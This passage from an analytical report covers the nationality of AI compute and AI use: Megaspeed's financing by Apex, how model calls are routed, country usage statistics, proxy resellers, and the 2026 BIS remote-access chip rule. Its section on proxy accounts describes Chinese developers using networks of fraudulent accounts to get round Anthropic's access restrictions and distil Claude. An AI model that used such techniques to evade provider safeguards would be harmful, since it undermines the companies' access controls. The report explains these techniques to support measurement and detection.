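Filings also show that Apex financed Speedmatrix, Reuters reported in November 2026 (in Hindustan Times). Under an agreement dated 18 June 2024, Speedmatrix pledged computer and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights to Apex, which has a claim on those assets if Speedmatrix fails to meet certain obligations. The pledge was still active on 11 November 2026.

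A company's nationality can depend on whether it is judged by its shares or its financing, because shareholders and creditors have different rights. Shareholders normally appoint the directors and receive the profits. A secured creditor has no vote, but it can take the equipment if the company defaults, and its contract may restrict what the company does in the meantime. Megaspeed is Singaporean by shareholding, at least when its ownership is traced as far as Swiftdata. Its financing leads to Apex and then to Alibaba, whose business is mainly Chinese, though its top company is legally in the Cayman Islands.

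A cloud company's ownership can differ greatly from its financing. In a hypothetical example, shareholders in Singapore invest $5 million, a Chinese customer pays a refundable deposit of $95 million, and the company spends all $100 million on servers. The shareholders own the whole company, but the customer has provided 95% of its financing. If the company fails and the servers sell for $80 million, the customer gets the $80 million and loses $15 million, while the shareholders lose their $5 million. The customer bears most of the risk, but until the company fails, the shareholders' directors can still decide whom to serve.

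Megaspeed may resemble this company. Its internal records list a refundable deposit from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and another of $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. AsiaOne calls the second an order rather than a deposit, but both amounts work out to about $3.45 million per machine. Speedmatrix agreed to pay Aivres $3.2 million for each GB300 rack, or $3.8 million with the extra components. If these are similar machines, Apex's deposits would have covered almost the whole cost of the hardware.

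Large prepayments are common in this business, and a customer that pays billions to a small company would be foolish not to ask for security. Tencent's 30% advance to Oracle comes to about $2.1 billion, almost the same as Apex's larger deposit, but it gives Tencent no control over Oracle, which has many other customers and sources of money. A financing test therefore has to look at the creditor's share of the operator's funding:

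creditor's share = creditor's loans and deposits ÷ (all loans and deposits + shareholders' capital)

The public filings don't give these amounts for Megaspeed. According to Business Today, the available information doesn't show how much funding Alibaba provided, what share it owned, if any, or whether it had operational control. The internal records list large amounts, but these are approvals, and some of the money may never have been paid.

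The financing test can also produce strange results. Aolani's September agreement with Nvidia includes revenue sharing and credit support, so part of Aolani's capacity could count as American under the test, even when the chips are in the Philippines and a Chinese company rents them. Aivres has an American address but also has ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023. In the Megaspeed deals, the supplier, Aivres, therefore has a Chinese connection under the shareholder test, while the customer, Megaspeed, has one under the financing test.

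### Allegations and replies

The short seller Culper goes further than the filings, alleging that Alibaba may have channelled billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia chips. The deposits in the internal records make this more plausible, but paying in advance for legally rented capacity is not smuggling.

The US Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four other companies on 23 November 2026, citing a risk that they would divert advanced chips. The blacklisting is an administrative decision, and no court has tested the evidence for it. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips (The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). In that reply, Alibaba did not dispute that Apex financed Speedmatrix.

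Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. Nvidia says it is cooperating with congressional investigations. US authorities say Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025. The entry for the $804 million of GB300 racks from Aivres is dated July 2025, so Megaspeed could apparently still order from another seller. Nvidia now says it is completing its checks on Aivres and doesn't plan to sell to it. Aivres and Inspur did not respond to Reuters.

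### Evidence that would decide control

Neither shares nor loans are enough to identify who runs Megaspeed's machines. More direct evidence would come from contracts and from the computers themselves:

| Evidence | Would suggest that Alibaba has control | Would suggest that Megaspeed has control |
|---|---|---|
| Swiftdata's ownership records | The owner holds the shares on Alibaba's behalf | The owner is an independent investor |
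| Pledge and deposit contracts | Apex can veto budgets or replace managers | Apex can only recover its money after a default |
| Rental contracts | Apex has to approve other tenants | Megaspeed chooses its tenants and prices |
| Administrator accounts and system logs | Alibaba's staff allocate the machines | Megaspeed's staff allocate them |

The logs are probably the best evidence of everyday control because they record what people did with the machines, but the type of action matters. An Alibaba engineer who starts a training job on chips that Apex rents is acting as an ordinary tenant, while one who removes another customer's access is acting as the operator.

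A dispute between the two companies would also help show whether Apex controls Megaspeed. For example, the internal records include a $50 million refund of a deposit. The refund would suggest that Apex could give Megaspeed orders if Megaspeed had wanted to keep the money and its contract allowed it to, but it would be ordinary business if the contract required it.

Megaspeed said in November 2026 that it had hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its graphics processors and check its compliance with export controls. A count with serial numbers could show which chips are still in its data centres, but not who decides how they are used. If Speedmatrix defaulted and Apex enforced the pledge by taking the equipment, Alibaba would own the machines it had helped to pay for, and both tests would give the same nationality. Because of the blacklisting, taking the equipment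 would probably require an American licence.

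## Model access through cloud platforms, resellers and proxies

A company in Beijing can use an advanced American model without renting chips in Malaysia. It sends a request, known as a model call, to a model that someone else runs and gets an answer in seconds. Only text crosses the border, so customs offices record nothing, and a register of chip leases would list the company that runs the model rather than the one that sent the request.

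Most figures on AI use by country come from the companies that handle calls to AI models. Each company handles one part of a call's route and assigns the call to a country based on what it can observe in that part.

### The route of one call

Suppose a translator in Jakarta asks a writing app to shorten a letter. A company in Berlin makes the app and runs it on rented servers in Amsterdam. It buys access to models from an American router, a company that offers many developers' models through a single account. The router passes the request to a cloud platform and asks the platform to run it in Frankfurt. The servers there are busy, so the platform runs it in Stockholm.

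| Party | What it can observe | Country it would record |
|---|---|---|
| App company | Translator's internet address, card and declared country | Indonesia |
| Router | Address of the app company's servers | Netherlands |
| Router | App company's billing address | Germany |
| Cloud platform | Router's account | United States |
| Cloud platform | Region the router asked for | Germany |
| Data-centre operator | Machine that ran the call | Sweden |

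Only the app company has any sign of the translator's country, and nobody further along needs to know it to do their job.

What a model's developer knows about its customers depends on how it sells the model. If the router buys directly from the developer, the developer's records show an American account. If a cloud platform sells the model, the platform usually signs up and bills the customer, so the developer relies on whatever information the platform passes on. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, made 47% of its 2025 sales through Amazon and Google, which collect payment from the customers, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

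Internet addresses, payment cards and account details are weaker evidence of a customer's location than they appear. An internet address identifies the last network the request left from. If the customer uses a VPN, a service that relays traffic through its own servers, the address belongs to the VPN. Similarly, many employers route their staff's traffic through one office, so the address is that office's. A payment card identifies whoever pays, and an account's country is whatever the customer entered on a form. The three can point to different countries even when nobody has given false information.

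### Calls that run in another region

Some cloud platforms offer to move calls between regions automatically, because chips for running models are expensive and demand peaks at different hours in different places. When machines in Frankfurt are full, for example, a call can run on idle ones in Stockholm instead of being turned away. A customer may be able to restrict calls to one region, allow any region in an area such as the European Union, or let them run anywhere.

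In a hypothetical example, customers ask a platform to process 1 billion tokens a day in Frankfurt and 500 million in Stockholm. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) The platform moves 40% of Frankfurt's tokens to Stockholm, so Frankfurt processes 600 million and Stockholm 900 million. Customers requested processing in Germany for two-thirds of the tokens, but only 40% are processed there.

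As with the restatement of offshore securities, converting each country's total for requests into its total for computation requires knowing what share of requests moves between countries. The platform has this information because it routes the requests. An outsider who knows only where requests come from can't work out how busy the chips in either country are, and a jump in Swedish computation wouldn't mean that Swedes were using chatbots more. If the platform keeps these calls inside the European Union, the EU total is still correct, as it is for goods routed through Rotterdam.

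### What the published figures count

Three organisations publish often-cited country figures for AI use, but their units differ too much for the figures to be compared directly.

| Publisher | What it counts | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Use of the Claude.ai chatbot | 4.6 times its expected share | Largest total |
| Microsoft | People aged 15–64 who use AI products | 63.4% | 31.3% |
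| OpenRouter | Tokens, by the account's billing location | 9.21% of the total | 47.17% of the total |

Anthropic's *Economic Index* measures whether a country uses Claude.ai more or less than its working-age population would predict:

usage index = country's share of Claude.ai use ÷ country's share of working-age population

Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9 in the first edition with country figures. In a sample from February 2026, Anthropic attributed 1.6% of Claude.ai traffic to Australia and gave it a score of 4.1, behind six countries including Singapore and the United States.

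The country scores cover only the chatbot and leave out companies that call Claude through its API, the channel that software uses to send requests. Anthropic publishes an analysis of API traffic, but it includes only customers who buy directly from Anthropic, so it also excludes those who get Claude through Amazon or Google.

Anthropic's customer base can look mostly foreign or mostly American depending on which channel is measured. Nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025), but the United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales that year. Subscriptions brought in only $789 million of about $4.6 billion in sales, and usage-based payments brought in the other $3.8 billion. If Americans paid for 20% of the subscriptions, they must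 have accounted for roughly three-quarters of the usage-based sales.

### Microsoft's estimate of users

Microsoft counts people instead of traffic. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, start with telemetry, the usage data that Windows computers send to Microsoft, and find the share of users who visit sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. They multiply this by a factor for how many people in the country have a computer or tablet. Then they estimate use on phones from the country's general ratio of mobile to desktop traffic, and combine the two:

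AI user share = desktop share + mobile share − (desktop share × mobile share)

The last term subtracts people who use AI on both a computer and a phone, assuming that using it on one makes a person no more likely to use it on the other. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the real overlap is probably larger and expect a slight overestimate, but the error may be more than slight for high-use countries. If 40% of working-age people in a country used AI on a computer and 40% on a phone, the formula would give 64%, close to Singapore's published figure. If they were all the same people, the true figure would be 40%. Correcting for this would lower other countries' figures too, so Singapore's high rank is more reliable than its percentage.

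Privacy choices affect the estimate directly. Users can refuse to send telemetry, and in parts of Europe the vast majority do. Where the share of users who agree is below the global average, Misra and colleagues blend the country's figure with the world's:

adjusted share = world average × (1 − r) + country's raw share × r

where r is the country's opt-in rate divided by the average opt-in rate. Suppose a country's raw share is 40%, the world average is 15%, and the opt-in rate is half the average. The adjusted share is 27.5%. This is a reasonable way to handle a thin sample, but it also means that part of the published number for such a country describes the rest of the world.

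Misra and colleagues warn that their data are limited in Russia, Iran and partly China. In a blog post, *AI Diffusion or AI Visibility*, AIport objects that their report uses such data without meaningful correction, and that some domestic activity is recorded abroad, which lowers the local figures. AIport also argues that a threshold of 90 minutes a month defines AI use too narrowly. This last objection seems to misread the method. Misra and colleagues introduced the threshold because infrequent users would pull the AI share down. That makes sense if the threshold removes people who barely use the computer at all, in which case it would raise the published share.

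Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of working-age adults who used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, and puts Singapore second to the United Arab Emirates, at 70.1%. Hwang, a reporter for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, gives figures of 31.3% for the United States and 17.8% for the world. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) republishes Microsoft's numbers and describes them as estimates scaled up from Microsoft's platforms, though its title doesn't mention the scaling.

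### OpenRouter's billing locations

OpenRouter routes requests from millions of users to more than 300 models. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed over 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. They used each account's billing location rather than internet addresses, which they describe as typically imprecise or anonymised.

Billing location does not always show where a model is used. Some customers pay through a third party or share an organisation's account, and a large company may put staff in several regions on one bill. Nvidia's old sales table had the same weakness. The definition is also ambiguous, because the billing location can come from either the payment method or the account registration, and a customer may have given a different country for each.

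The online version, OpenRouter's *State of AI*, attributes 47.17% of tokens to the United States, 9.21% to Singapore, 7.51% to Germany and 6.01% to China. The United States and Canada together account for 49.07%, but the table of continents gives all of North America only 47.22%. The two tables must cover different tokens or assign some of them differently. The discrepancy of nearly two percentage points is larger than Singapore's lead over Germany, so the data are less precise than the two decimal places suggest.

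These shares also cover only one company's traffic. They leave out a developer in Shanghai who calls a Chinese model directly from its maker, so China's 6% doesn't measure its share of the world's AI use. The language of the prompts can't settle how much of the traffic is Chinese either, because programmers anywhere may write in English. Simplified Chinese accounts for 4.95% of tokens, less than China's share by billing, so at least a sixth of the tokens billed to China were in some other language.

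### Singapore's use per head

Singapore ranks near the top of all three sets of figures. Many of its roughly 6 million people are well paid and work in offices, but multinational companies also put their Asian headquarters there, and much business from elsewhere passes through. It is therefore unclear how much of Singapore's AI use is by people who live there.

Income can account for the Claude.ai score. Anthropic found that a 1% higher GDP per head went with a 0.7% higher usage index. Singapore's GDP per head is roughly $90,000 and Australia's roughly $65,000. Starting from Australia's score of 4.1, the relationship predicts:

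4.1 × (90,000 ÷ 65,000)^0.7 ≈ 5.1

Singapore's actual score of 4.6 is a little lower, so routed traffic isn't needed to explain it. The test is rough because the scores come from different editions of the index and Singapore's GDP includes foreign companies' profits that its residents never receive. Using a lower income figure that reflects what residents receive would leave some of Singapore's use unexplained.

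Microsoft's figure is also evidence that people in Singapore use AI a lot. It is based on computers that visit AI sites, so it wouldn't rise if an office in Singapore paid for colleagues in India or a server there relayed API calls.

OpenRouter's figure is another matter. Per resident, Singapore has about 11 times as many tokens as the United States. Microsoft puts the share of Singapore's people who use AI at about twice the American share. If Singapore's residents also used twice as many OpenRouter tokens per head as Americans, they would account for about 1.7% of the total:

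47.17% × (6 million ÷ 340 million) × 2 ≈ 1.7%

That leaves about 7.5 of Singapore's 9.21 percentage points, or four-fifths, for something other than ordinary use by residents. Some of this traffic may come from software companies in Singapore rather than from China or other countries. Programming made up more than half of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, and coding requests often exceed 20,000 tokens each, so a few such companies could use as many tokens as a large number of chatbot users.

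Other signals would narrow the possibilities, though not completely. All four of these cases have a Singapore billing address:

| Who is using the model | Likely internet address |
|---|---|
| A resident | Home, office or phone network in Singapore |
| Staff abroad whose regional headquarters pays | Another country |
| Foreign customers of a Singapore software company | Data centre, often in Singapore |
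| Foreign customers of a proxy service | Data centre, often in Singapore |

OpenRouter could spot the second case by comparing billing locations with IP addresses. The last two cases would look alike, because a lawful app and a proxy both relay other people's requests from a server.

Relayed traffic can especially distort the figures for small places. The Seychelles scores many times higher on Anthropic's index than countries with similar incomes, plausibly because of VPN or proxy traffic. It has little more than 100,000 people, so an amount of relayed traffic too small to notice in Japan's figures can multiply its score.

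### Anthropic's rule on owners

A developer may also want to know who owns its customer. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that companies from unsupported regions, such as China, had kept using its services through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic extended its restrictions to organisations whose ownership subjects them to control from those regions, wherever they operate, including any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there.

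ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary Spring is therefore Chinese under Anthropic's 50% ownership test, although invoices list it as Singaporean. The test doesn't cover loans or deposits, so Anthropic would need other evidence to judge a case like Megaspeed's.

The rule also makes Chinese-owned companies' use of Claude harder to measure. Before it, a Chinese-owned subsidiary that used Claude openly from Singapore left a truthful company name, which an analyst with access to the accounts could have traced to its parent. Now the subsidiary has to stop using Claude or hide its identity. If recorded use by Chinese-owned companies falls to zero, the fall could reflect less use, better concealment or both.

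### Accounts that stand in for other users

Some users conceal their access to a model by going through a proxy service, which holds accounts in places where the model is on sale and relays requests from people who couldn't buy access themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says the developers were collecting answers for distillation, which means training one model on the output of another.

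Some of the accounts were with Anthropic and others were with cloud platforms that resell Claude, so no single company could count all the accounts in a network. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic attributed the traffic using IP addresses, details of the requests and information about the infrastructure, in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same activity.

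A second disclosure, Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), has larger numbers. The daily averages in the last column make the different periods easier to compare:

| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May–July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May–July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
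| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total traffic was a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily average was over half of Alibaba's. DeepSeek's traffic was counted over two weeks, which may have been unusually busy.

Counts like these grow as investigators find more. In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba was behind 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. The September figure is five times as high, but the two periods overlap, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice. The increase may include both new traffic and older traffic that Anthropic had missed.

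The Moonshot case has the clearest evidence on location. Anthropic says that over ten days Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, no more than an ordinary user might send. A count by apparent account location would have placed most of the accounts in those two countries, but the customers sending the requests included an engineer working for a large Chinese state-owned company.

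Those customers thought they were using Kimi, Moonshot's model. A router that passed a request to Moonshot would also have recorded Kimi, so the record could be wrong about both the model that answered and the user's location. Some of the conversations that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi sent to Claude came from routing services popular in the United States and Europe. It would therefore be wrong to reassign all of these exchanges from Singapore or Japan to China, since a request that began in Munich, for example, only passed through China.

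Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request for comment made outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Alibaba had not answered the state-run Global Times about the June allegation by the time of *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), which quoted a Chinese expert who called such allegations an attempt to hold back China's progress. China's commerce ministry rejected the broader American accusations as groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

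The ministry's argument is mainly about whether distillation is wrong. That matters less for measurement, because relayed requests distort country figures even if training on the answers is acceptable. The attributions are harder to assess because Anthropic competes with these companies and has the only complete copy of the logs, though American agencies have made similar accusations.

OpenAI also told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that obscured where requests came from, according to Just Security. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giants accuse Chinese rivals of mass data theft* (2026) reports that OpenAI made similar accusations to lawmakers in February 2026. Google published its own account of such distillation earlier in the year, according to Anthropic. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização*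 (2026) reports that an advisory from American agencies on 8 September named six Chinese companies and covered Claude, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

Ordinary customers also buy relayed access. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell Chinese customers access to Claude. Some resellers set up companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign the contracts, according to DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*, which is based on a South Korean newspaper's report. Counting use by the location of the contracting company would assign their customers' use to those places.

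Nobody has published the share of each country's traffic that proxies relay, which is needed to correct the national statistics. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how widespread distillation is in China's AI industry. They also don't give Claude's total traffic, so the 151 million exchanges can't be expressed as a percentage of it.

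### Moving a tenth of a country's traffic

Even without measuring what share of a country's tokens really comes from users elsewhere, an analyst can test how much a plausible share would matter. This table uses OpenRouter's published shares and an invented figure of 10% for the portion of one country's tokens that really came from users in China.

| Country | As published | 10% of Singapore's tokens moved | 10% of US tokens moved |
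|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 47.17% | 47.17% | 42.45% |
| Singapore | 9.21% | 8.29% | 9.21% |
| Germany | 7.51% | 7.51% | 7.51% |
| China | 6.01% | 6.93% | 10.73% |
| All others | 30.10% | 30.10% | 30.10% |

Reassigning a tenth of Singapore's tokens to China raises China's share by 15% and leaves the order of the countries unchanged, while reassigning a tenth of America's raises it by nearly 80% and puts China second. Singapore draws suspicion because its use per person is so high. The possibility that some tokens counted as American were used in China deserves at least as much attention, because a small error in the American figure would change China's share far more and resellers do set up companies in the United States.

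The order of Singapore and China is fairly fragile. If x is the fraction of Singapore's tokens that belongs to China, the two countries are equal when:

9.21 × (1 − x) = 6.01 + 9.21 × x

This gives x = 17%. Any larger share would put China ahead.

The same correction has a different effect on per-capita figures. If a tenth of Singapore's Claude.ai use came from elsewhere, its index would fall from 4.6 to about 4.1, level with Australia's. Adding that use to India's total would hardly change India's index, because its working-age population is so much larger.

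### Better location signals and their cost in privacy

A publisher could compare several signals and assign a call to a country only when they agree, labeling the rest as unknown. Suppose OpenRouter checked the tokens billed to Singapore and found that all signals pointed to Singapore for 70% of them, the signals other than billing clearly pointed to China for 10%, and the signals conflicted for 20%. If the unknown tokens could belong to either country, Singapore's share would be between 6.4% and 8.3%, and China's between 6.9% and 8.8%. OpenRouter couldn't then tell which share was larger, but these ranges would reflect what can be known from the records better than a ranking to two decimal places.

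Matching signals don't prove where users are, because a proxy service with a company, payment card and server in Singapore would pass all three tests even if its users were elsewhere. Patterns across accounts are more revealing, such as shared payment methods and synchronized requests, both of which Anthropic found in DeepSeek's traffic.

But this kind of analysis intrudes on people's privacy, because data that reveals a proxy can also identify a person. In the February case, Anthropic used the details of requests to trace some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. Some people also use a VPN because they fear their own government, and a company that worked out their real country would create a record they had tried to avoid.

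A publisher doesn't have to keep such records to produce national statistics. It could assign a country or "unknown" when the call arrives, add the tokens to a daily total and discard the address. It could also merge countries with only a few customers, whose totals might otherwise reveal what one company does. But without the records, nobody could correct the totals after discovering a proxy network. Keeping the records for a few weeks, with access limited to fraud investigators, would be a compromise.

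Resellers and routers could report how their customers' use divides between countries without naming the customers. Suppose a developer sells 100 million tokens to an American router, which reports that 45 million went to American customers, 20 million to German ones and 35 million to others. The developer should replace its original entry of 100 million American tokens with these three, because adding them to it would count every token twice, as happens with re-exports. A German customer may itself be an app company with users in Jakarta, so it would have to report too, which small firms would find a nuisance. Resellers whose business is hiding their customers' locations won't report honestly, if at all.

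Surveys can measure AI use without network data. An interviewer can ask people in Singapore whether they used an AI product in the past month, whether they used it for work, and who paid. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, small enough to distinguish 40% from 64%, both of which Microsoft's method could produce from the same desktop and phone use. Misra and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT, but note that comparable surveys are scarce outside the United States.

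A survey can't replace traffic data, because respondents don't know how many tokens they use, may be wrong about which model they use, as Moonshot's customers were, and may not say so if they get round a ban. It would work best alongside the other figures. If a survey found that use by Singapore's residents was only twice the American level, while the country's tokens per head were still 11 times the American level, most of the difference would have to come from companies or relayed traffic, and OpenRouter would know which accounts to examine first.

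## Tracking chips after sale by parent company and by location

Better figures on AI use depend on companies and survey respondents volunteering information, but governments can require companies to provide it for chips. In November 2026 the United States began requiring companies that sell or host AI chips to find out where their customers' ultimate parent companies are headquartered. Some American lawmakers also want a way to check each chip's location, and Nvidia already requires some customers to run monitoring software. The headquarters rule and location checks are both meant to limit China's access to advanced chips, but they would also produce records of who rents the chips and where they are, which analysts now have to estimate.

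### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, released "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" on 16 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it has applied since 19 November even though the public can comment until January.

A company now needs a US licence to send advanced AI chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides or will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or one of about 20 other places under US arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran.

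Classifying companies by headquarters avoids some of the problems with registered addresses. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese, and so does Alibaba, although its top company is legally in the Cayman Islands. The rule covers data centres anywhere outside the United States. An article on the rule in the National Law Review (2026) explains that a chip in an American data centre has not been exported, so Chinese companies can still rent there.

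The rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre in Norway has used its chips for local customers for two years and then rents them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence.

Capacity at several data centres counts together if they share computing work, even if their only link is digital. Two sites that each rent 500 H100s to the same Chinese company are each below the threshold, but exceed it together if they work as one system.

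### Total processing performance

TPP measures a chip's speed, adjusted for the length of the numbers it works with:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate is a multiplication followed by an addition, so the 2 counts both steps. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion individual operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, but the bit length is half as large, so the TPP is the same. The threshold in H100s is therefore:

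12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

If a chip has different TPP values at different bit lengths, the highest one counts, according to the official definition, which the customs-services company Gomsa (2026) reproduces. The definition also ignores the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros. The National Law Review's estimates for other chips are:

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
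|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

TPP and H100-equivalents can give different estimates of a chip's computing power. A B300 has about 2.5 times the 16-bit rating of an H100 but 3.4 times the TPP, probably because it is especially fast on 4-bit numbers. Converting TPP directly into H100-equivalents would therefore overstate a cluster of B300s by more than a third.

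The threshold of 758 H100s is low. At the server power and cooling ratios used earlier for cloud sites, that many chips need between 1.2 and 1.7 megawatts, whereas BIS's May 2025 guidance suggested extra scrutiny of data centres above 10 megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced, would have let each customer buy more than twice that much computing power a year without a licence. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would be about 108 times the threshold. Even the 200 AI servers that a Beijing company took over there in 2025 would be about twice the threshold if each had eight H100s.

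### Renting below the threshold

BIS says that an older control also applies when a covered company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power. The two tests catch different arrangements:

| H100s in the data centre | Rented to a Chinese company | Above 12 million TPP | Above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,000 | Yes | No |
| 600 | 600 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 600 | No | No |

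A Chinese company that rented 600 H100s at each of 20 large, unconnected data centres would have 12,000 in total without triggering either test. This would be a bad way to train a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and linking the sites would bring them under the rule, but it would be practical for running a finished model, where each request needs only a few chips. The records could therefore be much better at showing where Chinese companies train models than where they run them.

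Law firms also describe the count differently. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a count of the access that covered companies receive at a data centre, which suggests adding the companies' access together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends tracking each customer group against the threshold. If a data centre had 20 unrelated Chinese tenants with 600 H100s each, they would be far above the threshold if counted together but below it if counted separately.

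### Customer checks and monthly reports

To show that it didn't know of a prohibited use, a chip seller has to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the problem first. This now gives server builders, which usually know only their own customers, a strong reason to ask about those customers' customers.

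The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction to BIS by the first business day of the next month. According to a second article in the National Law Review (2026), each report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

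Suppose an American server builder sends 50 racks, each with 72 B300 chips, to an American cloud operator's subsidiary in Malaysia. The report would list the destination as Malaysia, the ultimate parent as American, the exact product, and the quantity as 50 racks. An analyst could work out that 3,600 chips had gone to an American-owned site in Malaysia without guessing the price per server or the share of a customs code that was AI hardware. Nvidia's revenue table would show only a sale to an American customer.

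Totals from these reports would show how much new computing power American companies are installing in the five countries, which analysts can now estimate only roughly. But the reports leave out companies without American parents, such as most local cloud operators. Other filings cover some of those:

| Record | Covers | Shows |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly report | Recipients with American parents in the five countries | Parties, parents, destination, product and quantity |
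| Licence application for the five countries | Other recipients there | Proposed shipments |
| Licence application for remote access | Foreign data centres serving covered companies above the threshold | Proposed or continuing access |
| Recommender filing | Data centres using the exemption for recommendation systems | Customer, TPP provided and checks made |
| Customer-check records | Data centres that buy the chips | Ownership of their customers |

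The recommender exemption covers computing used only to rank or suggest existing products or content, as TikTok does with videos. Katten notes that the rule's preamble seems to contradict the exemption, because under the preamble operators of such systems need a licence after 90 days. If the exemption stands, filings made under it would directly identify some Chinese tenants.

An earlier rule, from January 2026, created a similar source of information on chips sold to China itself. The Federal Register notice requires applicants to list remote users by location and ultimate parent, and requires the Chinese buyer to screen its customers.

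None of these records can be used directly as a statistic. A licence application describes a shipment that may never happen, and companies give BIS their customer-check records only if it asks. BIS generally treats licensing information as confidential, so outsiders would need it to publish totals. The monthly reports also cover transactions rather than installed chips. If an American company imports 1,000 chips into Singapore and later moves them to its Malaysian subsidiary, both transactions could be reported, giving a total of 2,000 chips. Re-exports create the same problem, but the names and product details would make these duplicates easier to find.

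### Tenants, resellers and lenders

A supplier may file its monthly report months before an American cloud operator decides who will rent the chips. The report's field for additional end users may not cover those tenants, because in export control an end user is normally whoever receives and uses the goods, and a cloud tenant never receives them. A lease to a company in Jakarta needn't appear in any report or licence application. If the operator rents enough chips to a Chinese company, however, it needs a remote-access licence, since the exemption for American companies doesn't extend to that part of the rule. Tencent's lease of about 100,000 chips from Oracle should therefore appear in an application if the two companies want to continue it.

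Resale is harder to detect. Say a Malaysian operator rents 3,000 H100s to a Singapore company, which rents 1,000 to each of three customers, one of them Chinese. The rule covers indirect access, so the Chinese customer's 1,000 chips count and put the operator above the threshold. But if the reseller falsely says that all its customers are Singaporean, the operator will record 3,000 chips under Singapore and none under China. Katten advises data centres to ban unauthorised resale in their contracts and reserve the right to audit customers, and an audit could reveal the reseller's false claim.

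The rule also applies to a tenant outside the covered countries that trains models for Chinese companies or provides models to them. Data centre operators would find this hard to verify. An operator that rents 5,000 chips to an American AI company can't see which of that company's users are in Beijing, and the AI company may not know either if those users connect through a proxy.

The monthly reports do not list lenders, and the customer checks cover only "direct or indirect ownership or control". Apex's financing of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary would probably not appear in the records unless an investigator asked for the loan contracts and decided that they gave Apex control.

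### The dispute over BIS's authority

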